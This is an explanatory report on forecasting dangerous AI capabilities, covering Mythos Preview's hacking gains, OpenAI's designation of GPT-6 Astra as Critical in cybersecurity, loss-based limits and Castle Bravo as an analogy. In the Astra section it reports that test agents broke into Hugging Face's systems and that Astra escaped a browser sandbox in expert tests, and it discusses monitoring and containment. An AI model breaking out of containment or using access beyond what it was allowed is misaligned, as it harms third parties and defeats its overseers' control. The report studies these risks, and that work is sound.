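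Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used an older checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

An index of hacking skills is also an average, so it can hide differences in the same way. Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure exploit building, and the evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may reflect spending rather than greater ability. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search with the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

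The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already run several AI tools on their code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage at this task is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. The sharp change may therefore have been mostly in using flaws rather than finding them. That still mattered a great deal, because a model that can already find flaws becomes much more dangerous once it can also use them.

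Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5, in June and said that it was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview and that its ability to do AI research was on the expected trend. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 29.2% for Mythos Preview. One small gain over two months is too little evidence to tell whether hacking skills are now improving faster, and Anthropic has since released two more versions. But a forecast based on the steepest slope in the system card would probably have been too high for Mythos 5.

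### Why nobody had the right tests in advance

To forecast exploit building before the run, Anthropic would have needed a test on which its earlier models scored above zero and a much better model could still score much higher. ExploitBench comes close, because it divides building an exploit into 16 abilities and tests each separately. Opus 4.6 never reached the end, but it made some progress on the middle stages, where older models made none. Those results would have shown a forecaster that the skill was starting to appear.

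ExploitBench and ExploitGym both came out after Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues say that when Anthropic announced the model, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what it could do. Epoch AI's cyber index relies on both new benchmarks, so in April it could not have shown the full size of the jump, let alone before the training run.

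## GPT-6 Astra, 2026: a developer that could not rule out its own danger threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety policy. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers as GPT-6 Astra. The policy requires strong safeguards during the development of a model this capable, so OpenAI had good reason to forecast Astra's hacking ability before training. It doesn't seem to have published such a forecast, and it made both judgements by testing a model that already existed.

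### What safety frameworks require

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can do either of these things:

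- find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a thief, an employee or the model itself could do severe harm from inside the company.

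A developer can therefore test a finished model, find that it is High, and still add safeguards in time. But if the test shows that the model is Critical, the developer has already been working on it without the safeguards it needed.

The framework requires OpenAI to add safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will reach Critical. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI must also choose a checkpoint during development and test it. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to make a forecast before a training run, write it down or publish it, so these duties apply only if the company has made one.

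The testing duty is much firmer. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. OpenAI decides in advance which scores, called "indicative thresholds", would suggest a High or Critical model. A group of company leaders then weighs the results with other evidence and can ask experts for deeper testing.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement would be hard to recognise in time even with good tests. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research agent, or if, for several months, it has cut the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024. OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator, since the company could confirm it only after months of very fast progress. The models of September 2026 still seemed some way from being superhuman research agents. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's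 agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Other developers' frameworks have also relied mainly on repeated testing. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for new tests each time effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in methods, doubled. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a fourfold increase triggered a new assessment, and staff informally forecast whether further training would change the results before the next assessment. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, used "early warning" tests meant to identify models approaching the dangerous level some way before they reached it.

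The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to forecast. Developers who sign it must divide risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The code requires more than the company frameworks do, but a developer could comply with one estimate covering several years and never forecast the result of a particular training run.

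### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

| Date | What OpenAI did | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Began planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity | Rising scores of earlier models |
| February 2026 | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical | A few days of preliminary tests, plus expert assessments |
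| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run | A security incident and the early evidence on Astra |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical | Further tests |
| 3 September | Began the release | Its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its August conclusion the night before, after tests "over the past few days". It has not said exactly how far Astra's training had progressed. The model could already carry out long coding and hacking tasks, so pre-training was probably finished or nearly finished. OpenAI also said it had paused part of the training that summer, so some training remained.

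By September, OpenAI had stronger evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the exploit-building benchmark on which Mythos Preview had fully succeeded with 21 of 41 vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra gained control of the program far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

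Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, as soon as the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are impressive, but they don't quite match the wording of the threshold. A Critical model can exploit "many" well-defended critical systems, and OpenAI described expert tests on one browser and one operating system. Someone had to judge that a model able to break into these could break into many others. That seems reasonable, and OpenAI may have had further evidence that it withheld for security reasons. But even when it could test the finished model, the company needed several weeks and some extrapolation to decide whether Astra met the threshold. A forecaster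 would have had to predict both the model's skills and OpenAI's judgement before training began.

### What "cannot rule out" means

The August announcement described what OpenAI knew about Astra and did not establish what the model could do. In an example with invented numbers, a developer initially gives its new model a 10% chance of being Critical. The model then passes a test that 90% of Critical models and 30% of less capable ones would pass. The chance that it is Critical rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. The model is still three times as likely to be below the threshold, but a careful developer would not rule out a 25% chance.

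Experts then watch the model break into a well-defended browser, which 80% of Critical models and 5% of the others could do. The chance that the model is Critical rises to 84%, so the developer can reasonably call it Critical. OpenAI's two statements may reflect a similar change, although OpenAI published no probabilities.

A developer can be right to treat a model as Critical while believing that it probably isn't, if missing a Critical model would be much worse than putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If it would be 20 times as bad, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance that the model is Critical is above 1 in 21, or about 5%.

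OpenAI regards the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on the model's capability. An attempt can show that a model has a skill, but not that it lacks one. As models get closer to a threshold, developers should expect to say "cannot rule out" more often, even about models that turn out to be below it.

OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical threshold can't be scored as a forecast, because it would have been true whether or not Astra turned out to be Critical. If OpenAI had said in August that there was a 60% chance it would designate Astra as Critical by October, that would have been a forecast, though not one made before training.

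### Earlier designations made as a precaution

OpenAI had twice before treated a model as dangerous without being sure that it was. In June 2025 it said its models were approaching High in biology. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools, with the safeguards for a High model. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice make a biological weapon. In February 2026 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking.

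Before the February decision, OpenAI had publicly warned that its models were getting better at hacking. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that their scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking puzzles, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected its next models to continue on this path. This seems to be the closest it came to publishing a forecast of hacking skill. The forecast was right about the direction but gave no score or date. The puzzles also could not have helped much with the Critical threshold, because at 49 points every three months, scores would have reached the 100% maximum by early January.

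Assuming that every new model might be High is a sensible way to cope with poor forecasts, because it requires no prediction about any particular model. If the assumption is wrong, the developer has mainly wasted some effort and annoyed some users. Making the same assumption about Critical is much more burdensome, because the developer would have to apply the strictest safeguards to its own research too. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made that assumption before August. About seven months passed between its first model treated as High in cybersecurity and its first Critical one.

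### What it cost to find out late

In July, before the announcement about Astra, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that OpenAI's research environment could not reliably contain even its weaker models. OpenAI was therefore already tightening security when it learned how well Astra could hack.

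OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the work that followed. The company isolated programs written by its models, cut risky work off from the internet and extended automatic monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. On 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to the new systems. OpenAI said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

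The Hugging Face incident would have made some of this necessary anyway. But on 7 August OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements, so some work on the model had been going on under weaker ones. OpenAI's own rules would have required the stronger safeguards earlier if it had forecast that Astra would probably be Critical.

Those rules weren't ready either. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it was still promising to do so. It paused parts of Astra's development and continued others under the new controls, then decided in September that the safeguards were good enough for release. Whether this satisfied the rule to halt depends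 on whether controls introduced in a few weeks count as the missing standard. The timing suggests that Astra reached the threshold sooner than OpenAI had planned for, although the company may have had other reasons for the delay.

OpenAI released Astra cautiously. On 1 September it declined to say when it would make the model broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It at first restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and warned other customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

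### Safety cases for a run that has not finished

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run longer than the rest. It said it would first train smaller models, test its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning the models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place, but published no forecast of what the run would produce.

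This resembles a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged developers to agree on standards for testing new models and red-teaming their safety cases (looking for weaknesses in the arguments) before first use, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

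A safety case for continuing a training run is harder to write than one for releasing a finished model, because it has to cover abilities the model may gain by the end of the run. The 2025 framework lists several claims a developer might make about a model that could misbehave. One is that the model isn't capable of causing severe harm on its own. Another is that it couldn't cause such harm whatever its skills, because it can't reach the outside systems it would need. Before or during training, the first claim depends on a forecast of dangerous skills, which no developer has shown it can make reliably. The second depends mostly on the security of the developer's computers, which its engineers can test in advance. A developer that forecasts badly should rely on the second, although a very good hacker might find containment flaws the engineers missed.

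### The losses that Pachocki published

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published a plot of how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text. His measure, log-perplexity, is the same as pre-training loss, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. The GPT-4 forecast also used OpenAI's own code as its test text.

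The middle column of this table converts each loss into the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" skills in cybersecurity and mathematics |
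| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The first ChatGPT and a model that solves open mathematical problems differ by only about ten percentage points in the middle column. Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these skills would appear at these losses. He expects further transformative skills to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. OpenAI staff had said much the same about GPT-4.5.

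OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions suddenly began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi accepts this account but points out that it doesn't prove the lower loss caused the jump, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

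### What outsiders can and cannot check

The plot lets outsiders see how much OpenAI's pre-training has improved, which they could previously only guess. thezvi notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 therefore came from post-training, particularly from teaching models to reason, so an analyst who had forecast loss perfectly for those years would have expected little change.

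OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the losses it predicted for these models, so outsiders still can't tell how good its forecasts were. They can't verify the results either, because the test text is private. Microsoft could compare its own model directly because OpenAI gave it access to the text and both companies tokenize text the same way. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

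Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested reporting bits per byte when developers divide text into tokens differently. Bits per byte is the loss divided by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes in a token. A model with a loss of 0.80 and four-byte tokens needs 0.29 bits per byte, so it predicts text better than a model with a loss of 0.65 and three-byte tokens, which needs 0.31, despite its higher loss. The same problem might affect OpenAI's own plot, because the company changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the figures allow for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned whether the shape of the curve is real. thezvi doubts that the shape is an error, but says OpenAI admits that the amount of test text is small.

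Pachocki himself listed other weaknesses, according to the summary in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. One is that nobody knows the minimum possible loss on this text, so it is hard to say how far away the next set of skills is. Suppose the gap above the minimum shrinks as compute grows, with an exponent of −0.10, as in the earlier invented example for GPT-4, and a developer wants to cut its loss from 0.80 to 0.69 without improving its methods. It needs about 96 times as much compute if the minimum is 0.50, and about 2,900 times as much if the minimum is 0.60. Better methods could reduce both figures, and Pachocki thinks AI could help find many such methods as soon as 2027.

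### A limit based on loss

Pachocki published the figures partly to argue for shared limits, under which developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. He did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

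Developers can predict loss, which gives it a great advantage over hacking skill as the basis for a limit. OpenAI could not say before training whether Astra would be Critical, but it could probably say quite accurately whether a planned run would take the loss below 0.70. Choosing the number is difficult because Pachocki's own table of skills comes from hindsight, and a limit set that way could be too low to prevent the next dangerous skill or so high that it stops harmless models.

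A developer could also keep improving its models without lowering their loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how quickly this happens in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pre-training loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of companies like OpenAI, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would carry over, especially since a cap would give developers a reason to put much more effort into post-training.

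## Castle Bravo and other nuclear tests that missed their predicted yield

The designers of the first hydrogen bombs also had to predict the strength of devices they could not cheaply test at full size. On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated one of these bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the explosion remains the largest the United States has produced.

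### What the designers expected

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the designers' best estimate of the yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was at least twice any of these figures.

It is less clear whether the designers thought 15 megatons was possible. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives a predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons, which would make the result almost double the maximum. But the official history *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) cites a message the designers sent on 18 February 1954, less than two weeks before the test. In it, the designers gave an upper limit about as high as the actual yield and wrote that this limit was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations".

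Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Pentagon agency, so they may have been inclined to defend the people who planned the test. Still, the message is good evidence because the designers sent it before they knew the result. The two ranges may also differ because 4 to 8 megatons covered the yields the designers thought likely, while 15 megatons was the highest yield they could not rule out. OpenAI made a similar distinction in August 2026 when it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

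The task force running the test used the estimated maximum yield to plan how to protect people and the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, was more cautious. In December 1953, while pressing Los Alamos for an official figure, he ordered aircraft to keep far enough away to be safe from a yield above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this order may have prevented immediate deaths.

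According to *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland, 1982), a fire destroyed instruments on an island across the atoll, and radiation forced staff to abandon camps they had planned to reuse. They lived on ships for the rest of the test series.

### The lithium-7 error

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Bravo's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, which produced its own tritium during the explosion. When a neutron hits an atom of lithium-6, the atom splits into helium and tritium. The tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases a fast neutron, which can split another lithium-6 atom.

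Only about 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, the more common form. A fast enough neutron also breaks lithium-7 apart, producing helium, tritium and another neutron, but the designers had treated it as nearly inert. The extra tritium caused more fusion than they had calculated.

Most of Castle Bravo's design worked. The previous year, scientists had separately tested the small fission bomb that set off the fusion fuel, and it yielded 61 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), within the expected 50 to 70. Bravo's solid fuel ignited as intended, and the test was so successful that the United States dropped its rival liquid-fuel designs from the series.

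The forecast could still be badly wrong because being right about the other reactions did not make up for leaving one out. Suppose a designer calculates 6 megatons from the known reactions, give or take 10%, and gets a range of 5.4 to 6.6. Better measurements of those reactions might narrow the range to between 5.7 and 6.3. If an omitted reaction adds another 9 megatons, the designer has only become more confident in the wrong answer. (In a real bomb the reactions feed one another, so their contributions don't simply add up.)

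Earlier tests could not have exposed the mistake. The Ivy Mike test in 1952 had produced 10.4 megatons and shown that a very large fusion explosion was possible, but its fusion fuel was liquid deuterium, so it provided no evidence about how lithium-7 would behave in such an explosion.

### The people harmed, and why yield was only part of the cause

Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. The task force evacuated Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet report that about 665 island residents were overexposed. The 23 crew members of the Japanese fishing boat Lucky Dragon developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September.

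The radiation exposure limit for test staff was 3.9 roentgens over 13 weeks. According to Martin and Rowland, 28 American servicemen on Rongerik had readings of up to 78 roentgens, and three sailors from the boat unit at Bikini had readings of 85 to 95. Another 37 sailors on two ships had small radiation burns, which healed.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even without the unexpectedly high yield. The height and shape of the cloud do not depend strongly on yield. The cloud from Union, a later test of about 7 megatons, rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles wide within ten minutes, similar to Bravo's. The sector in which planners expected dangerous fallout was only 15 miles wide where it began. After Bravo, the task force began calculating the danger zone for aircraft by treating the source of the radiation as an area instead of a point.

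Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed a shift in the wind. The task force's scientists rejected this. They had forecast the important high-altitude winds to within about 10 degrees, a normal error, though in an unlucky direction.

Measurements from all the tests suggest that yield is a poor predictor of fallout. This table shows the external dose that someone living on Rongelap throughout the series would have received from five of the tests.

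| Test | Yield (megatons) | Dose on Rongelap (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 | 180 |
| Romeo | 11 | 11 |
| Koon | 0.11 | 6 |
| Union | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Yankee | 13.5 | 1.7 |

Koon was by far the weakest explosion, but it put more fallout on Rongelap than Union or Yankee did. One reason is that the task force set off Bravo and Koon on land or reef, which threw up heavy particles that soon fell back to earth, and the other three on barges. The wind also differed from day to day. A perfect forecast of Bravo's yield would therefore have given the islanders limited help without a better forecast of where the fallout would go.

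### The rest of the 1954 series

Bravo was the first of six tests. Martin and Rowland say its effects on the later tests included changes to their predicted yields, and the revised figures survive. Yields in the table are in megatons, and a dash means that there was no revision or that no reliable figure is available.

| Test and date | First forecast | Range | Forecast revised after Bravo | Actual yield |
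|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 6 | 4 to 8 | – | 15 |
| Romeo, 27 March | 4 | 1.5 to 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Koon, 7 April | 1 | 0.33 to 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| Union, 26 April | 3 to 4 | – | 5 to 10 | 6.9 |
| Yankee, 5 May | 8 (a different device) | 6 to 10 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Nectar, 14 May | 1.8 | – | 1 to 3 | 1.69 |

The revised figures come from a schedule issued in mid-April, after the Romeo and Koon tests. But the figures for those two tests don't match their results, so the designers probably calculated them before the tests.

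Raising the forecasts helped in some cases. Romeo yielded 2.75 times its original forecast but only 1.4 times the revised one. Union yielded about twice its original forecast, which was within its revised range. Yankee still yielded 1.4 times its revised forecast, even though the designers had by then tested several of their solid-fuel bombs.

The revision made Koon's forecast worse, raising it from nine times the actual yield to nearly 14 times. After Bravo's designers left out something that increased its yield, it was easy to assume that the next error would be in the same direction. Koon came from a different laboratory, at Livermore in California, and its yield was low because the design heated the fuel too early.

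The yields of Bravo, Romeo and Koon all fell outside the ranges in the table. Nobody seems to have recorded how confident the designers were in these ranges. If they were 80% ranges and the errors were independent, all three yields would fall outside them less than 1% of the time. The errors were not fully independent, since Bravo and Romeo both used fuel with a lot of lithium-7. But there were misses in both directions, which suggests that the ranges were too narrow.

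The series also casts doubt on lithium-7 as the full explanation for the excess yields. If all of Bravo's lithium could react, rather than the 40% the designers expected, the bomb had 2.5 times as much usable fuel as they thought. Its 15-megaton yield was also 2.5 times the 6-megaton forecast, but this match is mostly a coincidence, because no bomb burns all its fuel. The same calculation for Romeo, whose lithium was only about 7.5% lithium-6, gives 13 times the forecast yield, far more than the actual yield. For Union, whose lithium was 95% lithium-6, it gives a yield only about 5% above the forecast, but the actual yield was about twice the first forecast. The designers must therefore have underestimated something else about Union.

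The results still helped the task force's scientific leaders decide what to test next. Kunkle and Ristvet report that Bravo's success made the device originally planned for Yankee obsolete. The leaders cancelled it, although it was already assembled, because it might have been the most powerful yet and they saw too little reason to explode it. They replaced it with a solid-fuel bomb. Koon's failure showed that another planned device would not work, so they cancelled that too.

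### Trinity and North Korea

Scientists had been much less sure of the yield before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and some at Los Alamos ran a betting pool on it. Norman Ramsey chose zero, the laboratory's director Robert Oppenheimer 0.3 kilotons, Hans Bethe 8 and Edward Teller 45. Isidor Rabi won with 18, reportedly because he arrived late and it was the only number left. The official estimate was later about 21 kilotons, and a 2021 Los Alamos reanalysis raised it to about 25.

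The betting pool was a game, not the laboratory's formal forecast, but a wide spread of bets was reasonable for a kind of device that nobody had ever exploded. Teller's bet was 150 times Oppenheimer's. Nine years later, the highest yield in the predicted range for Bravo was only twice the lowest. Such a narrow range was justified for the parts scientists had already tested, but much less so for the new fuel.

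North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, appears to have fallen well short of its predicted yield. North Korea reportedly told China shortly beforehand to expect about 4 kilotons, and a week later the US Director of National Intelligence put the yield at less than 1 kiloton. The device may have partly failed, as Koon did. But North Korea may also have exaggerated the figure to impress China, so it may not be what the designers expected. It is similarly unclear whether the expectations that OpenAI's Orion reportedly missed were its developers' actual predictions.

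### How far the comparison with AI holds

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses Bravo in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Before Trinity, physicists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Ord compares this with the mistake about lithium-7 and argues that such a record is not good enough to stake humanity's future on. He is warning against relying on expert calculations when an error could be catastrophic, not claiming that AI developers usually underestimate their models.

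The yield prediction for Castle Bravo failed because the bomb used a new fuel whose behaviour the designers had partly assumed. They were not extrapolating to a larger explosion, since the predicted 6 megatons was less than Ivy Mike had already produced. Bravo therefore resembles the arrival of reasoning models more than a larger pre-training run using the usual methods.

Lithium-7 also resembles the second mechanism that Hu and colleagues suggested, which is weak in small models and strong in large ones. Lithium-7 breaks apart only when hit by neutrons above a certain energy, so it would seem inert in experiments with slower ones. But physicists know which reaction they overlooked in Bravo and can measure it in a laboratory. Anthropic could explain only in general terms why Mythos Preview became so good at hacking, so it knows less about what to correct in its next forecast.

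The comparison is weaker when we consider what was being predicted. Yield is one physical quantity, which makes it more like pre-training loss than like a model's ability to hack. AI developers predict loss much more accurately than the bomb designers predicted yield. Marin's forecast of its loss was off by 0.2%, while Bravo's yield was 150% above its forecast. But no single quantity measures a model's many dangerous skills, and testers may still be finding them months after training ends.

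Developers can also test checkpoints during a training run and stop if one looks too dangerous, whereas a nuclear explosion is over too quickly for anyone to intervene. However, people can copy a finished model, train it further and use it again, which they cannot do with a bomb that has exploded.

Bravo is famous because it went wrong, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often experts make such mistakes. Few people remember Nectar, another Castle test, which came within about 6% of its first forecast. Historians can compare the Castle forecasts, including the wrong ones, with the results because officials recorded the forecasts and later released them. The equivalent record for frontier AI models is mostly private, if it exists.

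The task force's policy of protecting people against the maximum yield is probably the most practical idea to borrow. A developer could plan its security around the most dangerous model a run might plausibly produce, even if it expected a much weaker one. Choosing that maximum is difficult because nobody knows how to calculate an upper limit on how well a model could hack. A bomb designer, by contrast, can calculate an upper limit on yield, which is the energy the device would release if all its fuel reacted, including any part that is supposed to be inert.

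## How outside analysts did when forecasting the same models

Developers keep most of their forecasts private, but outside analysts have published many of their own. Some predicted a particular model's score, while others predicted the best score any model would reach by a certain date. Their results show how accurate forecasts based on public information can be. They are less useful for measuring the developers' advantage, because developers and outsiders don't seem to have published forecasts of the same score for the same model.

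### What a developer knows that outsiders don't

| Information | When the developer has it | What outsiders usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | Before training | Estimates from chip purchases and news reports |
| Training data and methods | Before training, though both may change | Very little |
| Results of small runs | Before training | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Plans for post-training | Partly before training | Very little |
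| Loss curve and checkpoints | During training | Nothing until release, if then |
| Internal tests | Once there is a checkpoint to test | Selected results at release |
| Release plans | Before training, though they may change | Hints and rumours |

The information in the first four rows can improve a forecast made before training. Checkpoints and internal tests come too late for that, but they still give the developer an advantage over the public. Release plans reveal little about what a model can do, but they help predict the best public score by a certain date, because a strong model still unreleased on that date won't count.

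GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. During those months, some people had access to scores that others were trying to forecast. One participant in two forecasting contests skipped the question on the exam benchmark MMLU because they had known GPT-4's result long before the public did.

### One outsider's forecast of GPT-4

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong published *GPT-4 Predictions*. The post estimates the model's MMLU score in four steps, using only public information.

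| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2,000 to 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips, running for one to six months | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Size and data | OpenAI divides the compute between parameters and text in roughly the best way | 175 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens |
| Loss | DeepMind's published scaling law applies to GPT-4 | 1.873 nats |
| Score | MMLU scores rise in a straight line as loss falls | 78.9% |

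DeepMind had fitted its scaling law to its own models in 2022. It has the same form as the one that Bhagia and colleagues later used for OLMo 2, with N parameters and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For the assumed GPT-4, the second term adds 0.061 nats to the floor of 1.69, and the third adds 0.122.

The author then fitted a straight line to five earlier models, ranging from GPT-J (estimated loss 2.134, score 27.3%) to Google's PaLM (loss 1.924, score 69.3%). On this line, the score rises by about 2 points each time the loss falls by 0.01. The author's follow-up post, *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, gives the forecast as 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 7 points higher.

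Each step could introduce errors. Readers pointed out at the time that OpenAI might have used more than 15,000 chips. The loss estimate assumes that OpenAI's methods and data were no better than DeepMind's. The straight line can't hold indefinitely, because it reaches 100% at a loss of about 1.77, which is above the floor.

The compute estimate alone could explain the miss. Epoch AI later put GPT-4's compute at about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the forecast. That is enough to train, for example, 300 billion parameters on about 12 trillion tokens. With those figures, the same formula gives a loss of 1.830 and the same line gives a score of about 88%, slightly above the real one. The other steps may still have been wrong, with errors that cancelled out. The author says the forecast missed because it ignored improvements in methods. But OpenAI knew its planned compute before training, and on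 this calculation that figure would have raised the forecast by several points.

Whether a 7-point miss is large depends on how it is measured. It is 8.1% of the actual score, which the author considered fairly accurate. One reader objected that the forecast implied 20.6% wrong answers when GPT-4 gave only 13.6%, so it predicted about 50% more mistakes than the model made. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested forecasts of overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute and found an average error of 6 points. GPT-4 used about nine times as much compute as PaLM, the largest model the straight line was based on, so a 7-point miss was fairly ordinary.

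The author made the forecast after GPT-4 had finished training, but without knowing its results. The retrospective suggests that much the same forecast was possible in early 2021. That seems too optimistic, because both DeepMind's scaling law and PaLM date from 2022. A remark by Altman also misled the author into predicting that GPT-4 would handle only text, when it accepted images too.

OpenAI published no MMLU forecast, so nobody can measure how much better its staff would have done than outside forecasters. Some outsiders thought forecasting was pointless. *gpt-4 prediction*, an essay written before GPT-4's release, gives no numbers because its author doubted that anyone's would be more than "trivially informed".

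### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, began collecting forecasts of benchmark scores in 2021. He paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate predictions, and asked forecasters to predict the best score any model would reach by 30 June of each of the next four years.

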